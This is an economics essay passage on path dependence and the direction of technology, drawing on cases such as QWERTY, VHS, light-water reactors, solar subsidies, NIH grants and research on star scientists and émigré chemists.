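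David's claim that QWERTY is much worse than its rival therefore looks weak, but his account of how it won has held up better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with the role of typing schools. They argued that the manufacturers of rival machines could have offered lessons to their customers, but didn't show that many had done so in the years that mattered. Even if QWERTY and the Ideal keyboard were about equally good, the timing of touch typing could still have decided which one won, so an early event could have changed the direction of the technology.

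### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that economists use evidence for a weak kind of path dependence to make a strong kind seem plausible. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with the contest between two home videocassette formats, VHS and Betamax.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. This would be true of video if the two formats were equally good and VHS happened to win. In the second degree, the choice turns out to have been a mistake, but nobody could have known that at the time. For example, Betamax might have been the better format in the long run, but early buyers couldn't tell. In the third degree, the mistake was avoidable. People knew enough to choose the better format and could have arranged to do so at an acceptable cost,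 but ended up with the worse one. This could have happened if most buyers preferred Betamax but didn't know that the others did too.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common. They think the third is rare, because anyone who can see a better outcome can profit from bringing it about. In the example where B starts at 4 points and A at 10, a company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. It would have to cover a gap of 6 points for the first customer and a little less for each one after that, until B matched A after 20 adoptions. This would cost 63 points in total, which the company could recover from later customers, for whom B would be worth much more than A. If the company waited until A had 50 adopters, catching up would cost about 207 points, even if A attracted nobody else in the meantime.

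This argument depends on two things that Arthur left out of his model, foresight and an owner for the technology. As Puffert observes, foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. Some technologies also have no owner, such as a keyboard layout whose patent has expired, so nobody has much reason to pay for their early use. Individuals are no less important under this argument, but the outcome depends on a company that bets on the right design and can afford to lose money for a while, rather than on an accident.

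The history of home video supports Liebowitz and Margolis on one point, that a head start is not enough to win. Sony brought out Betamax in 1975, a year before its Japanese competitor JVC brought out VHS. But Sony had chosen a cassette about the size of a paperback, which at first recorded for only an hour. The larger VHS cassette recorded for two, enough for most films. JVC also found more manufacturers willing to make its format, and by the end of the decade VHS was well ahead.

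Whether the better format lost is still disputed. IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued Arthur's working paper, describes Betamax as technologically better. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was notably inferior. The answer depends partly on whether one cares more about picture quality or about being able to record a whole film, which evidently mattered a good deal to buyers.

Once VHS was ahead, owning a VHS machine made it easier to exchange tapes, and video shops had more reason to stock VHS films. VHS's early advantage in recording time could therefore keep helping it for many years, even though Sony soon reduced the difference. VHS probably got ahead because buyers preferred it and then stayed ahead partly because it was already ahead. That makes the outcome less accidental than the usual story suggests, but it still depended on a design decision that Sony could have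 made differently.

### Path dependence without a mistake

David answered his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). He argued that path dependence describes how an outcome comes about, and that an outcome can depend on its history without being inefficient. On the island where drivers choose a side of the road, for example, history decides between left and right, but the two may be equally good.

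He also objected that the three degrees sort outcomes by how good they are, not by the process that produced them. Liebowitz and Margolis do define the first degree so broadly that it includes a factory that keeps an old machine because it has already paid for it. That kind of dependence on the past normally ends when the machine wears out, whereas a keyboard layout can outlast the machines that use it.

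The third degree, by contrast, is so narrow that David thought almost nothing could satisfy it. Suppose a different standard would make everyone 10 points better off, but retraining would set each person back 3 points and getting everybody to switch together would set them back another 8. Switching would leave everyone 1 point worse off, so they are right not to do it. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no failure here unless people could have known better, and acted on it, at some earlier date. David would point out that people would lose those 11 points only because of the earlier choice. If the first few users had chosen differently, everyone would have had the 10 points without retraining or organising a switch.

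The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because they are asking different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets make mistakes that somebody could profitably correct, while David asks whether different early events would have led to a different outcome. David's question is the relevant one for the direction of technology, and Liebowitz and Margolis concede much of his point when they accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common.

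In his 1999 paper, David described what a historian must show to establish a case. At some point there must have been several workable paths, each of which would have persisted once people started along it. The choice among them must have been either an unintended result of what many people did or the decision of somebody who gave little weight to the consequences that later mattered. He uses "historical accident" to mean a cause that had nothing to do with those consequences, though it can be a rational one.

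The width of railway track, or gauge, is a good example. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle where the rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that gauge for the first modern railways. Builders of new lines then matched the gauge of the lines they connected to. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although Puffert reports that most engineers have favoured a wider one. Without Stephenson, somebody else would certainly have built railways, but they might well have used a different gauge.

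### The Navy's reactor

Nuclear power is a more important case than keyboards or video cassettes. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs were also serious candidates in the 1950s. Britain and France built reactors cooled by gas, with graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canada developed one that used heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind.

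In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors to the US Navy. The Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines, and under Hyman Rickover it put most of its effort into light water. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's organisation already had a design it knew how to build. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a light-water reactor developed from a naval project.

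American manufacturers gained experience from the naval and early civilian reactors, and the US government helped sell light-water reactors to Europe. By the time the alternatives were ready to compete, light water had a long lead in experience. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water around 1969.

This case passes David's test because several designs were workable and the Navy chose among them for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity on land. The Navy's funding also resembled a large number of free adopters in Arthur's model, since it paid for the early learning without anyone in the Navy asking whether light water would be the best choice for a power station.

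Cowan reported that many engineers considered light water inferior to other reactor designs. Whether they were right is harder to establish, because nobody invested as much money in the other designs or gained as much experience with them. In Cowan's later model of this problem, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, people improve a technology each time they try it and also learn more about how good it is. They can therefore settle on one option while knowing very little about the rest. A central planner who cared about the long run might experiment for longer, so Liebowitz and Margolis classify the model as third-degree path dependence, at least in principle.

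The Navy's programme, however, was a large, deliberate government project rather than a small event, so it is better evidence for the influence of a powerful early customer than for that of chance. It is also unclear how much depended on Rickover. Any navy that wanted a compact reactor might have chosen light water, and he may have mattered more for how soon and how forcefully the Navy pursued it. The lock-in was also incomplete. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and Britain ran gas-cooled ones for decades, which shows that a government willing to support its own design could keep it in use.

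### Running history again

All of these cases share a weakness because each happened only once. We can't tell from QWERTY's win how often it would have won if history were repeated.

The economist Neil Kay argued in *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* (2013) that QWERTY suited the machine it was designed for so well that it would nearly always win if history were rerun. In a companion paper, *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he examined foreign variants such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, and found that each was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs and the technical problems of its time.

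If Kay is right, David was wrong to treat QWERTY's victory as a lucky break. But much depends on where an imagined rerun of history begins. If it begins once Remington is selling a typewriter with bars that jam, a layout that prevents jams has a real advantage. If it begins before Sholes, somebody else might have built the first successful typewriter, using a wheel or cylinder of type as other inventors did within a few years, and that machine wouldn't have needed QWERTY. Kay's argument also leaves David's point about persistence largely intact, since people still use QWERTY on screens, which have no bars to jam.

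Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to rerun a small market, which historians can't do with the 1880s. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

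The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any large difference between the worlds had to come from chance and the influence of earlier participants on later ones. The researchers used downloads in the independent group to measure how appealing each song was by itself.

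In the worlds where people could see earlier downloads, popular songs were more popular, unpopular songs were less popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the screen. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song that ranked in the top five for appeal had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

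The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere by chance. This is roughly what we would expect from the calculations with unequal groups, since a clear difference in appeal usually outweighs a lucky start.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts describe a further experiment, with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they reversed the download counts so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular. Most of the songs falsely shown as popular did then become more popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

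These experiments are the most direct evidence that identical conditions can produce different winners, but they are weaker evidence about lock-in. Downloading one song doesn't prevent anyone from downloading another, and a song doesn't work better because other people own it. Technologies that have to be compatible, or that improve with use, create stronger pressure towards a single winner than anything on the website did. But companies put much more effort into comparing machines than teenagers put into choosing a free song, which should make the companies' choices depend less on what others have chosen.

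### When a better rival escapes

Lock-in is most likely when the benefits of adoption keep growing and are large compared with the differences between technologies. Arthur found that if those benefits level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared a market until the 1920s because mills had different cotton, and one machine was more efficient while the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

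A new rival has a better chance while most of the eventual users have yet to choose. When VHS appeared, very few households owned a video recorder, so Betamax's early sales were small compared with the sales to come. By 1932, in contrast, two generations of typists had learned QWERTY, and a newcomer who chose Dvorak's layout would have had trouble finding an office that used it.

Changing to another technology is also easier when people can do it one at a time. Typewriter manufacturers could offer both QWERTY and the Ideal keyboard on otherwise identical machines, which let them switch between the two cheaply. In 1984 the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to something close to Dvorak's, so users didn't need a special machine for the other layout. Few people used the switch, which is some evidence that the benefit was small, although each user would still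 have had to learn to type again. A railway company can't change its gauge alone without cutting its trains off from its neighbours' tracks.

When everyone has to switch technologies together, somebody has to organise and pay for the switch. Arthur warned that a subsidy to the losing technology may be either too small to have any effect or large enough to drive out the winner, so it is difficult for a government to keep both alive. He suggested that the government could instead pay for people to try promising technologies that few have explored. This is cheapest before anyone knows which technology will win, but that is also when the government knows least about what it is paying for.

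Sometimes an outside development breaks the lock-in. David's example is American telephone service, where regulation had long protected a single dominant company, AT&T. Microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, let other companies carry long-distance calls without laying wires across the country. This weakened AT&T's position and helped bring about its break-up about thirty years later.

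## The case that incentives and policy set the direction

The US Navy influenced the direction of nuclear power by paying for one kind of reactor. According to the theory of directed technical change, this is how technologies normally get their direction. Inventors work on what is rewarded, so anyone who can change the rewards can change what people invent.

The British economist John Hicks gave an early version of the argument in 1932. He argued that when something firms need becomes more expensive, people invent ways of using less of it. As the economist Daron Acemoglu recounts in *Distorted Innovation* (2023), historians later applied the idea to whole countries. H. J. Habakkuk thought that nineteenth-century American technology reflected a desire to economise on skilled labour, which was scarce there. Robert Allen suggested that Britain industrialised first because its workers cost more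 than those in the rest of Europe or in China.

Hicks's argument is incomplete because high wages alone don't explain why inventors would concentrate on saving labour. A pound saved on coal is worth as much to a firm as a pound saved on wages. Economists returned to the problem in the 1960s, but they used ad hoc rules for the direction of invention, and in Acemoglu's view their results depended heavily on the exact rule. Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 published models in which inventors choose between fields by comparing the profits they would make in each.

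### Price and market size

Suppose an inventor can design machines for either of two groups of workers, who make different goods. In the framework of Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, the relative reward for choosing the second group is:

V₂/V₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

V₁ and V₂ are the profits from inventing a new machine for each group of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the goods each group makes, and L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers in each group. β is the share of income from each good that goes to workers rather than to the makers of the machines.

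The first part of the formula is the price effect. When a good is expensive, machines for making it are worth more and its producers also buy more of them, which is why the exponent 1/β is greater than 1. The second part is the market-size effect. An inventor can sell more copies of a machine if more workers can use it.

The two effects usually pull in opposite directions. A scarce group of workers makes few goods, so those goods tend to be expensive, but the group is also a small market for machines. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two goods they buy when the relative price changes by 1%.

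As an invented example, suppose the second group has four times as many workers as the first, both groups start with equally good machines, and β is a half, which makes the exponent 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price, p₂/p₁ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative reward, V₂/V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 |

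If buyers switch easily between the goods, the larger group's extra output lowers the price of its goods only a little, and inventors earn twice as much by inventing for that group. If buyers hardly switch, the price falls so far that inventors earn more by inventing for the smaller group, as Hicks would have expected.

The first row may help explain why so much recent industrial technology favours educated workers. Their numbers rose greatly in the United States and other industrialised countries around the 1980s, when this bias seems to have accelerated.

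An economist who chose the elasticity after seeing the outcome could explain almost any direction this way, so a fair test needs an elasticity estimated from other evidence. Medicine allows a cleaner test because changes in the age of a population alter the future market for particular drugs, and drug companies don't cause those changes. Acemoglu writes that the findings of a growing body of work, including studies of health care, energy and agriculture, broadly agree with the theory.

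### Why one inventor makes little difference

The formula also shows what happens when an inventor refuses to choose the better-paid work. For the case in the first row, suppose there are 100 inventors, all equally good at designing either kind of machine. As more of them design machines for the larger group, that group's goods become cheaper and the reward for further inventions falls. The rewards become equal when 80 inventors design for the larger group and 20 for the smaller.

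If one of the 80 inventors joins the 20 on principle, work for the larger group will pay about 3% more than work for the smaller one, which gives someone else a reason to move the other way. Once that person moves, the split is 80 to 20 again, and the first inventor has changed only who does which job.

A government that doubles the reward for serving the smaller group has a much larger effect. Inventors move until 50 work in each field, and they stay there as long as the government keeps paying. A research funder can do the same with grants, and a large buyer with orders. Drago points to the American space programme, which gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market and was also an early customer for renewable energy.

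However, the theory assumes that any inventor in the example could do what any other did, so it isn't evidence that inventors are replaceable in this way. If one of the 80 had an idea that none of the other 99 would ever have had, the number of people in each field would recover after she left, but the idea would be missing.

The theory also leaves open whether a particular official or minister matters. If one government declines to subsidise a technology, another may subsidise it a few years later for the same reasons the first had to do so, which would make the first government replaceable too.

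### When a temporary subsidy has a permanent effect

In the example with 100 inventors, the effect of the subsidy ends when the payments do. It can last much longer if inventors build on earlier work in their own field. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues studied this possibility in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), using a model in which firms produce goods from "dirty" inputs, such as coal energy, and "clean" inputs, such as solar energy.

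Suppose the dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and the clean one a productivity of 50. The reward for improving either is proportional to its productivity, because a 5% improvement is worth more on a more productive technology. Everyone therefore works on the dirty technology, which improves by 5% a year while the clean one does not improve, so the gap grows and nobody ever has a reason to switch.

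A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the reward for clean research moves all inventors to the clean technology. After 15 years, that technology's productivity passes 100, and the government can end the subsidy. Inventors will stay because clean research is now more profitable. This resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, except that the leading technology improves through research rather than use.

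If the government waits ten years to start, the dirty technology's productivity will have reached 163. The subsidy must then more than triple the reward for clean research and last 25 years instead of 15. Acemoglu and colleagues argue for acting early because delay lengthens the transition. The economy grows slowly during that period, since inventors are improving the less productive technology.

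The result depends on whether the clean input can replace the dirty one. If producers need both, a better clean input lets them make more goods, so they demand more of the dirty input too. That raises the reward for improving dirty technology, and inventors may go back to dirty research as soon as the subsidy ends. Acemoglu and colleagues claim that temporary measures are enough only when the clean input can replace the dirty one well enough.

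They also recommend combining a carbon tax with a research subsidy. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do now, and the subsidy changes what researchers work on. A government that used only the tax would have to set it excessively high to achieve both.

This was a change from earlier economic models of climate policy, including William Nordhaus's DICE model, in which policy couldn't affect the rate at which technology improved. Hémous, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, has since gone further. In *Green Innovation* (2024), he attributes most of the difference in carbon dioxide emissions per person between otherwise similar countries to their choices about the direction of technology.

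### Patents for cars

Carmakers are a good test of the theory because they can work on petrol engines or on alternatives that do the same job. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and colleagues, 2016) uses data on the patents of individual firms across 80 countries over several decades. It classifies patents for internal combustion engines as dirty and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean.

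Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Dirty patents could have risen too, because expensive petrol also rewards firms for making petrol engines more economical. Governments set a large part of the fuel price through taxes, so they have some influence over what carmakers invent, even without a policy on batteries.

Firms that had taken out more clean patents were also more likely to produce clean ones later, and the same was true of dirty patents. Firms tended to follow the kind of research that other inventors around them had done. Acemoglu and colleagues had assumed both patterns in their model, and Aghion and colleagues used them to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

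The evidence that fuel prices influence what firms patent seems stronger than the evidence that past patents do. A firm with excellent battery chemists in 1990 may still have had them in 2000, and would then have produced clean patents in both years even if its early work did nothing to help its later work. Researchers can try to adjust for such lasting differences between firms, but it is hard to remove them completely. Patents are also only a rough measure of technology, since a firm may patent a hydrogen car that it never sells.

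A 2023 review by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues again reports path dependence in firms' choice between green and dirty innovation. Three of its four authors also wrote the 2012 paper, so it is not really an independent check. The literature on prices is broader, and the review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

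### How solar panels became cheap

Drago calls energy one of the most profound examples of people deliberately developing one technology ahead of another. Governments and investors supported renewable power for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, which were once much cheaper.

Solar panels are the clearest example of this effect. In today's money, a panel cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and costs well under a dollar now. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the resulting demand.

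Over these decades the price fell by roughly 20% each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. If that relationship is causal, early buyers have far more influence than later ones. When the world has made 1,000 megawatts of panels, an order for another 1,000 doubles the total and cuts the price by about 20%. When the world has made 100,000 megawatts, the same order adds 1% to the total and cuts the price by about 0.3%.

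But the relationship could also run the other way, since people buy more panels when they are cheap. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik addressed this in a 2018 study by breaking the cost of a panel into its parts and working out why each had changed. They found that public and private research did the most to lower costs between 1980 and 2012, though savings from larger-scale production became nearly as important after 2001. They concluded that policies to enlarge the market had played a key role, because a growing market gave companies a reason to pay for research and build bigger factories.

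Subsidies therefore worked largely by getting many people to do useful work. No single engineer was responsible for the fall of more than 99%, and probably no single government was either. Without Germany's guarantee, Japan's programme would still have existed, but the market would have been much smaller for some years.

Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is lower, at about a third, and much of that comes from hydroelectric dams. His point about cost is sounder, since new solar power is now often cheaper than new fossil-fuel power.

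Solar panels would probably have become cheap eventually, as a defender of the inevitability thesis could argue, because sunlight is free and the panels are made of common materials. But the date matters a great deal, as it did with the safeguard in the earlier example, because coal plants emit carbon dioxide for as long as people run them.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The theory is easiest to apply to firms, which exist to make money. Academic scientists are also driven by curiosity and reputation, and they have spent many years becoming experts in their subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, to measure how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

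Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. A typical competition for this money offers $2 million to $3 million. Myers compared each scientist's earlier work with the aims of each competition and looked at who chose to enter. He used this to infer how much money scientists would want to move a given distance from their usual subject.

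In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an article about the research, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%. That is more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. An earlier version of the research paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year, or about the same total over a four-year grant.

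A 30% change is not very large. The American Council on Science and Health gives the example of a scientist who switches from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing one for another, using the same research animal and approach. The topic of a competition affected scientists' decisions to enter much more than the money did. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a competition in the top 1% for similarity to a scientist's past work had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to enter as one at the 80th percentile.

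Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A subsidy of this size evidently doesn't have the permanent effect that Acemoglu and colleagues described, at least on the individuals who receive it.

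These results are less discouraging for funders than they may look. Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. His estimates also concern scientists who already have a specialism. A funder that pays for doctoral students in a neglected subject doesn't have to pay them to change direction, although it will wait longer for results.

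High switching costs make science hard for governments to steer, but they also make individual scientists harder to replace, which gives more influence to those already in a small field. In the example with 100 inventors, a 3% difference in reward was enough to attract a replacement for the one who left. If switching fields costs millions of dollars, a 3% difference will attract nobody, and a field may do without a departed specialist until somebody new has trained.

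### When the market chooses badly

Even if incentives set the direction of technology, that direction may not benefit people. Acemoglu's example is that Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that supplements work.

Drago gives several reasons why profits and social benefits can differ. The most familiar is that some technologies harm people who neither buy nor sell them. He expects harmful technologies to create demand for products that reduce the harm, which he calls countermarkets. This works when the people harmed are willing to buy these products. It works much less well for climate change, because someone who buys clean power pays the whole cost and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. Without a tax or subsidy, that countermarket would be far too small.

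Research also skews toward products that sell for much more than they cost to make. Suppose a preventive treatment and a cure do equal good and each costs $100 to produce, but the first sells for $300 and the second for $900. The inventor of the cure makes four times as much on each sale, so companies will put too much research into cures. Acemoglu mentions Yervoy, a melanoma drug that went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. He thinks automation also receives too much research, because wages can be higher than the true social cost of labour, and he has the same concern about AI that replaces workers instead of assisting them.

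To estimate the size of these distortions, Acemoglu reanalysed three studies, one on automation, one on medical research and one on cars (the patent study by Aghion and colleagues). He concluded that the distortions could be substantial in all three areas and that correcting them could bring sizeable benefits. He calls this evidence suggestive, which is fair because it relies on rough figures for the social costs and benefits of each technology. He also co-wrote two of the three studies.

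Opponents argue that governments would choose worse than markets do. The science writer Matt Ridley argues that innovation advances in many small steps, and that governments inevitably hamper it when they try to influence its direction. Acemoglu accepts that governments have in many cases backed the wrong technology. He cites research finding that recent Chinese industrial policy did not raise firms' productivity, and that traditional US Defense Department research contracts became less effective over time. Open-ended defence funding for new areas did better, as did South Korean and Finnish support for broad sectors such as heavy industry.

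His own position lies between the two. He thinks competing firms and scientists should do the experimenting, while the government corrects the measurable errors in their incentives. To set a carbon tax, officials have to estimate the damage from carbon, but they don't have to know whether solar panels, wind turbines or something else will turn out best. This argument answers much of Ridley's objection to taxes, but it is a weaker defence of policies like Germany's, which paid specifically for solar power and so required somebody to judge that solar could improve further.

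Taxes also do little to help when researchers themselves cause the problem. Acemoglu notes that they may crowd into a subject because it is exciting or good for their reputations, and may fail to coordinate on a more productive alternative. No one can measure the benefits of an approach that nobody has tried, and he concedes that it is hard to tell from outside whether a popular subject is a passing fad. The first people to work on the alternative may therefore have to start with little money or encouragement.

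## The case that particular people change what gets discovered

The theory of directed technical change treats inventors as interchangeable. Economists have tested this by studying scientists who died early, lost their posts or had to emigrate. These events usually have little to do with the state of the science, so what happens next is a rough guide to what the person had been contributing.

### When a leading scientist dies

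The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea on academic biomedical research. The researchers started with a list of 12,935 leading life scientists, about 5% of the profession, and picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

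To find out what each star had been working on, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers from the last five years of the star's life on which he or she was the last author, the place that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine found other articles on similar subjects by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords, without using data on who had cited or worked with whom. The researchers treated each resulting cluster as a subfield. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003, had published a paper in 1998 on how budding yeast forms spores. The algorithm matched it to a subfield of 72 related articles.

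For comparison, they found papers from the same journal and year by stars who were still alive, matching them on the star's age and the number of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was about the hepatitis C virus. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the deaths.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Earlier research cited in *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that collaborators' publications on all subjects fall by only 5% to 8% after such a death, so they seem to have changed subject more than they slowed down. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more in the subfield, and within five years their extra articles made up for the collaborators'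 decline.

The new articles differed from the old ones, so the stars look replaceable only in the sense that the subfield carried on at about the same pace without them.

| Articles by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All articles | +9% |
| Among the least-cited quarter of biomedical articles | −3% |
| Among the most-cited 1% | +38% |
| Citing earlier work in the subfield | −2% |
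| Citing only work from outside the subfield | +14% |
| Citing the star | +8% |
| Not citing the star | +16% |

The two falls in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but brought newer ideas from elsewhere, and they produced a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. They didn't generally overturn what the star had established.

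This is good evidence of a modest change in direction. People outside the star's circle published about 3.3 articles a year in an average subfield, so a rise of 8.6% is roughly one extra article every three or four years. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so these articles at least partly replaced ones they would have written on other subjects.

Azoulay and colleagues think the outsiders waited because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, rather than because the stars were blocking them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. After a star's death, outside work rose by about 13% if the star had an above-average number of citations, and by about 4%, which could be chance, if the star had fewer. Outsiders also seem to have entered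 less often when the star's collaborators held positions of influence, though these comparisons are less reliable because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

A scientist can therefore influence the direction of a field just by being in it, because others choose to work on something else. The study provides little evidence about another kind of influence, making a discovery that nobody else would have made, because most of the stars had presumably done their best-known work long before they died.

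It is also hard to say whether the influence is harmful. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars keep their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the implications for social welfare ambiguous, because a leader who keeps a young field focused may help it, and the chance of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. Biomedical research consists of many small, fairly separate groups, so the pattern might be quite different in particle physics, where everybody needs the same few machines, or in industry.

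### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" to retire. German professors were civil servants, so more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. The losses varied greatly between departments, and the government dismissed people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their department's research.

The economist Fabian Waldinger used this variation to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings, which Allied bombers later destroyed at some universities but not others. Waldinger (2016), *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. According to an earlier version, Waldinger (2012), the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists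 were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

The departments that lost scientists took nearly half a century to recover, far longer than it takes to fill a vacant post, partly because they hired weaker scientists afterwards. Losing a star did much more damage than losing an ordinary scientist because stars attract other good scientists.

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, tested whether the scientists who stayed did worse without their best colleagues, using data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. A later summary of his work, which he co-wrote, attributes the departments' decline to poorer hiring, not to lower productivity among the scientists who stayed.

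These results show that a department's scientists can be very hard to replace. They don't show that science as a whole lost as much as the department did, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on elsewhere, and the good young researchers whom Göttingen or Berlin failed to attract presumably worked elsewhere too. The results also measure how much research a department produced, so they provide evidence about the pace and location of research but hardly any about its direction.

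### The chemists who went to America

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied some of the dismissed scientists who moved to the United States. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those became professionally active in the United States. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas much of émigré physicists' work was secret.

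Moser and colleagues looked at the 166 US patent classes in which these German and Austrian chemists had patented something between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés had at least one patent in 60 of the classes. The other 106, where only other German chemists had patents, served as the comparison. The researchers then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

| | American patents per class per year, before 1933 | From 1933 | Increase |
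|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with an émigré patent | 149 | 287 | 138 |
| Classes with other German chemists only | 218 | 249 | 30 |

After adjustment for factors such as the age of each patent class and patenting by other foreigners, the émigrés are estimated to have added about 75 patents per class per year, an increase of 31%.

The émigrés might, however, have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore looked at the classes in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when those chemists had no reason to consider the prospects for research in America. American inventors later produced 57.8 extra patents a year in those classes, and the classes were 34 percentage points more likely than others to receive an émigré's patent. Dividing 57.8 by 0.34 gives about 170 extra patents a year for each class that an émigré entered, an increase of 71%.

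The second estimate may be higher because the émigrés had worse options than other chemists. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish, and American universities were more willing to accept biochemists than organic chemists. But the second estimate is reliable only if the dismissed chemists' old subjects had no other reason to grow in America. The effects also weaken, and in many individual years could be due to chance, when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue on its earlier trend. It seems fairly certain that the émigrés increased American invention in their subjects, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

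The increase came from people who were new to these subjects, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, which suggests that the émigrés drew new people into chemical invention instead of just moving chemists between subjects. Migration doesn't always have this effect. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians published less in the subjects that Soviet mathematicians brought with them after the Cold War, possibly because journals had limited space and universities had limited posts.

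American chemistry did, then, move towards subjects in which Americans had been relatively weak. The change was probably smaller for the world as a whole, since German chemists had already been working on those subjects. Dividing the effect by 26 to estimate each professor's contribution is also risky, because many younger refugee chemists, who had not yet become professors, worked in the same classes and probably contributed to the effect.

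### Who invents, and for whom

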